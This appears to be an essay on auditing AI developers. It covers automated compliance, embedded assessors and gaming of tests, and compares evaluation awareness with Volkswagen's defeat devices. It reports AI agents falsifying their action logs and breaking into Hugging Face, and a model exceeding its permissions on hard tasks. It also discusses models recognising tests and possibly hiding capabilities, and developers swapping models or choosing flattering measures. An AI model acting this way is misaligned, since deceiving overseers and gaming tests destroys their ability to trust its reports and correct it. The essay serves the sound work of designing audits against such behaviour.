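Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want to automate the legal check. They argue that a system is likely to have changed by the time a human assessor finishes, so only software can keep up. They propose an "Inspector", a program that compares the system with the law, and a "Mechanic", which fixes any problems the Inspector finds, for example by removing errors from a dataset. They alternate until the Inspector finds no more problems.

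The Inspector needs information that is complete, up to date and verifiable. If one relevant fact is missing, the Inspector may pass a system that breaks the law. Marino and Lane say that the first two requirements look technically feasible, although gathering the information would take a lot of work. Verifying information from an untrusted supplier who won't share the underlying data is harder, and they call it an open research problem.

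Software can readily check whether logs exist or a report is late. It's much less clear how it could assess whether a developer managed catastrophic risk adequately, since people haven't agreed on how to judge that either. The repair loop is also risky because the Mechanic can stop making repairs while faults remain, if the Inspector can't detect them.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, focus more on cost. They expect AI to run evaluations, write transparency reports and watch for incidents cheaply, and suggest that a company's proper use of such tools could count as evidence of compliance. They also propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would protect small companies from expensive rules, but a model could become dangerous before anyone had built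 a cheap tool for checking it, and the regulation would then take effect too late. The triggers therefore make more sense for paperwork than for safeguards against catastrophe.

### Assessors inside the company

An auditor could keep up with a company that changes every day by staying there. In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues set out how this might work for AI developers. An embedded assessor has roughly the access of an employee and usually works in the developer's offices. Other industries already do this. American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present, each nuclear power plant has at least two resident inspectors, and a banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

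Charnock and colleagues recommend giving assessors the same access as the company's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers. This includes three kinds of evidence:

- Systems: assessors could attack the live monitors and try to break out of the closed environments in which agents run.
- People: they could interview engineers, attend meetings and read internal messages.
- Documents: they could study incident reports, agents' logs and records of past decisions.

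The company would grant requests for more information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the assessors. To protect its secrets, it could log what they opened, limit what they took home and make them work on company laptops.

At a minimum, the assessors would examine the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents' access, and whether models stay aligned during training and use. The alignment check would include versions saved partway through training, because bad behaviour visible in them may be undetectable in the finished model.

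Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to fixed visits, partly because nobody knows in advance how long an investigation will take. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of their actions. Assessors who already knew the company's systems could have started sooner.

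The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and unresolved problems would go to the board. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious cases to reach a government body eventually, but accept that this may be hard to arrange while the assessments are voluntary. California's AB 1 would make embedded auditors compulsory.

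Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that embedding shortens the delay. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later. But Anthropic introduced its next models four days after that.

Edwards and Chiodo raised the obvious danger that the assessors will grow close to their hosts. Krywko reports that Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Employees may also move awkward conversations to places where the assessor won't see them.

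Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the company and control the text of their reports. Assessors would also rotate between reviews, or wait for a set period before taking a job with a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. Colleagues who don't work at the company would periodically review their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR.

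Rotation is the weakest of these for now, because so few people are available to rotate. METR's team at Anthropic had about two and a half full-time staff, and each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. Review by colleagues outside the building costs less, but they work for the same organisation, which wants to keep its access. The check would be more convincing if a second organisation repeated part of the work, as engineers did when they rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

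That kind of check requires evidence that Anthropic hasn't been willing to share widely. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions in METR's November report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give them the missing information. In a letter of 4 December, White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A second evaluator bound by the same secrecy rules as METR could check the work without the evidence becoming public.

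### Can auditors keep up?

Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, since nobody can audit a job they don't understand. Two and a half people can't do that at a large developer. He also thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Cotra raises the deeper problem that it's hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. More staff would help with Chiodo's objection but wouldn't settle hers, because the science needed to set such a limit is missing.

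Brundage and colleagues' approach suggests auditing the organisation as well as its products. At a bank that makes millions of payments a day, financial auditors test whether the bank's controls would catch a bad payment rather than checking every one, and their conclusion can hold for months. An AI auditor could likewise ask whether a developer always tests before release, whether anyone can stop a launch, and how quickly the developer fixes faults.

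This is a good reply where the law regulates conduct, as Illinois's does, but it is much weaker on whether a developer's models are safe. Jurkovic and colleagues attribute the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. If they are right, Anthropic's safety in July depended mostly on the factor that changes fastest. An auditor could find the same good procedures in place a year later and still not know whether the models had become dangerous.

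Auditors could find out who is right by rechecking their old findings. They might take 20 findings about a developer's procedures and 20 about its models, test them all again after every release, and record when each one stopped being true. If most findings about procedures lasted a year, yearly audits of the organisation would be worth having even at the current pace of releases. If they stopped being true as quickly as the findings about models, the sceptics would have a strong case.

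The auditors would also need to know whether good procedures lead to safer models. They could use a developer's procedures to predict how well its next model's safeguards would resist attack, then test the model and compare. To check the triggers, they could fully audit a few randomly chosen releases that the developer had described as minor. A few serious surprises would show that the triggers were missing important changes.

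## Can a developer or a model behave differently while it is being tested?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while breaking the legal limit on the road. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces the fraud to 2006, when Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They couldn't meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want, so they used software to cheat the test.

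The official emissions test runs a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a pattern of speeds that regulators have published. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. It admitted to putting the software in 11 million cars worldwide, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

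### How a road test exposed the cars

American regulators already required manufacturers to test some cars after sale, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory, choosing some at random. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither check revealed a problem. Choosing cars at random couldn't help, because Volkswagen's software would recognise the standard test in any car fitted with it.

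The evidence came from outsiders who were looking for something else. The ICCT, a research organisation, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars around California with portable instruments. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, give the results for nitrogen oxides:

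| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | About half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | Just under 40% of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | Within the limit on most routes, about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The engineers didn't name the makes or accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. They were right to be careful, because the BMW exceeded the limit on hills but only Volkswagen was accused of using a defeat device. A gap between laboratory and road results was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't prove fraud.

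Proving that Volkswagen had cheated took more than 18 months. Its staff gave regulators test results and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board demanded an explanation, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The regulators must have known that such cheating was possible. Yacobucci notes that the EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s, including in a 1973 case against Volkswagen.

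Europe had a warning too. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that cars emitted much more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the EU sped up several reforms:

- New models must pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test.
- National authorities must road-test some approved models that are already in use.
- Other national authorities must check at least one car for every 40,000 registered, and test the emissions of at least a fifth of those they check.
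- The Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.
- Recognised outside groups can run their own tests.

By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on the German market had met the new road limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre. Earlier cars approved under the same family of standards had averaged about 450. This was a large improvement, although the road limit was still twice the laboratory limit.

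The Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might now design cars to pass the road test, which excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C. Some follow-up checks also cover very few cars. By the Court's figures, the Netherlands might have to test the emissions of only three cars a year.

A company that knows exactly how it will be tested can pass without following the rule. An AI developer could give auditors a different model from the one its customers use, or it could prepare the customers' model for known tests and report only favourable results. The model could also recognise a test even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

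### Is the tested model the one customers use?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways a provider could sell one model under another's name, by using a smaller or compressed version, one with extra training, or an unrelated model. Research on this mostly concerns providers who give customers a cheaper model to save money. In an audit, the worry is that the auditor gets a more cautious model than customers do. This can also happen by mistake, for instance if a developer sets up a special account for the auditor and forgets to update it.

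An auditor with internal access can start by checking the developer's records. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the model file it tested, and the auditor compares that fingerprint with the one for the file on the servers that customers use. This works today, but the records also have to cover the model's instructions and safety filters. The auditor should also watch the developer compute the fingerprints, since someone could type a matching number into the log without computing it from the file.

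An auditor can avoid some of this by testing through an ordinary customer account, as an undercover shopper would, but still has to know which models answer the requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Nobody was hiding this, but evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the combination that customers would get. An audit report should state which one the auditor tested.

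Without internal access, an auditor can compare outputs. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method that needs about 200 requests:

1. The auditor collects one answer to each request and scores how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it.
2. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all of a model's answers more or less surprising. The method corrects for this overall shift.
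3. It then counts the answers that still look out of place and raises an alarm if there are too many.

The researchers tried this on 26 services they had classed as honest, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 7%. They also simulated dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations they tried.

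In one of the failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the requests resembled those of ordinary users. At a 10% substitution rate, the method never detected the substitute, even with 400 requests. This failure matters a lot for audits because a developer that wanted to mislead an auditor would probably use a model closely related to the real one.

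The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights to score the answers. The weights are easy to get for the two models in the study, which many independent companies run, but leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, so an outsider can't use this method on those models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that output comparisons in general often work poorly against realistic substitution.

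In principle, cryptography could reduce the need to trust the developer's logs. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it, without revealing the weights. Computing such a proof takes far more work than computing the answer, which has so far made it impractical for the everyday traffic of frontier models. Some AI chips can instead sign a statement of the software they have loaded, which takes less computation. The auditor would still have to establish that customers' requests go to those chips, and neither technique can show that the model is safe.

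### Choosing the measures and the dates

A developer can supply the right model and still make it look better than it is. European car makers had many legal ways to do this. The Court of Auditors reports that they could choose their testing body, did most of the testing in their own laboratories, and could test a new car model many times before inviting the official testers. Similarly, an AI developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test until it scores well, but may learn little about how the model handles anything else.

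*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor every six months for six years. Much of the earlier research on AI audits assumed that companies would follow the procedure honestly, and the simulation is meant as a simple way to test audit rules on companies that don't. It tests five reporting tactics, such as choosing the most flattering of several defensible measures, against five audit policies.

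Whether the company knew which reports the auditor would check made the biggest difference. If it knew, it could be honest in those and exaggerate in the rest, and none of the five policies ever caught it. Drawing the dates of the checks by lot didn't help if the company then learned them. When the auditor kept the dates private, it caught two simple forms of exaggeration in all 30 simulated runs. Auditors can still announce the number of checks, as Lin and colleagues recommend.

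The company could also hide an exaggeration by basing its report on fewer cases. Small samples have wide margins of error, so the auditor couldn't distinguish a modest exaggeration from chance, and four of the five policies failed to detect it. Requiring a minimum sample size caught this at the first audit, but would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report.

The simulated auditor always learns the true figure when it checks, which a real auditor can't expect to do. The simulated companies also have no profits or fines to consider, so the results can't show which tactic a real company would choose or how many companies cheat. The results are still a good argument against publishing audit dates and against letting companies decide how much evidence to provide.

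### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but a language model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one OpenAI model began to reason about its tests solely from training meant to improve its abilities.

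Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. These models date from early 2026 or before, so today's leading models can probably do better.

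A model that can spot tests when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity to find out whether they do. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it privately considered it might be in a test.

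In 6.5% of individual turns, signs that the model was aware of a possible test appeared only in its internal activity. The model mentioned a possible test in 1.1% of turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. Anyone who relied on what the model wrote would have missed most of the cases.

Anthropic considered the 29% low enough, together with other evidence, to conclude that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. Its later models seem more aware of being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by the model's internal activity. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of another system card from that month, Mythos 5 also showed significant awareness of being tested and didn't always put it into words.

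It's less clear how much this changes what models do. Anthropic saw only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A modest average effect could also hide a large effect in the few situations an auditor cares about most.

This makes good results hard to interpret, including OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a similar test, Astra did not take a forbidden shortcut that Sol had usually taken.

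*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong critique, points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its attempts at the shortcut test. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" and says it is not harmful in itself. Astra may have behaved well because it is better aligned, because it suspected a test, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

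Running more tests doesn't correct the error that arises when a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests should expect about six violations instead of 60, and would estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running 30,000 tests would still give an estimate of about 0.2%, with a smaller margin of error.

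The auditor can't correct the figure with a fixed safety margin either, because the error can go in both directions. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake, or might deliberately hide what it can do. Sometimes it is sensible to discard the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often recognised them as tests.

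An auditor can still confirm that a developer followed a procedure it promised, such as testing a model before release, even if the model recognised the test. But if the developer promised to release only models that score below some limit on a test of dangerous behaviour, a model that recognises the test could meet the limit without being safe. Because nobody would have lied, this would be harder to punish than Volkswagen's fraud and probably harder to discover.

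### What could catch it?

Unannounced and varied tests are the cheapest defence. They work best against a developer that prepares for known questions or dates, and less well against a model that can recognise tests it hasn't seen before. Auditors can use a tool such as Li and colleagues' to find which of their tests look most artificial, and replace those first. Auditors will still miss any danger they didn't think to test for, just as Europe's road test misses very cold days.

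Sampling real use comes closest to what the engineers in California did. An auditor could compare how often a model breaks a rule in tests with how often it does so in a random sample of customers' conversations. A large gap would need explaining, although it might have an innocent cause, such as harder questions in the tests. The auditor would have to protect customers' privacy, and an ordinary sample would contain few attempts at the most serious misuse.

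Evidence from real use also comes too late to inform a decision about release. Evaluators can partly get around this by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. But Li and colleagues found that the older model's style still affected how much these conversations seemed like tests, even after the researchers had replaced several of the latest messages.

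Auditors with internal access can find things that no conversation with a model would show. If they can read a company's code and messages, they might find a deliberate switch like Volkswagen's. If they can study a model's internal activity, they might find signs that it has identified a likely test, even when its output doesn't mention one. In Anthropic's analysis, 9.4% of turns were unclear, which suggests that this second method is still immature. A company can also destroy evidence, which was the basis of Volkswagen's obstruction charge. Brundage and colleagues don't think auditors can yet rule out serious deception, even with deep access.

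Whistleblowers may be the best protection against deliberate fraud. According to the charges against Volkswagen's managers, engineers explained the software to two of them in 2012, and both encouraged the engineers to keep hiding it. An engineer with a safe way to tell a regulator could have ended the fraud three years earlier. But legal protection doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak up, and employees can't report that a model has learned to recognise tests if nobody at the company has noticed.
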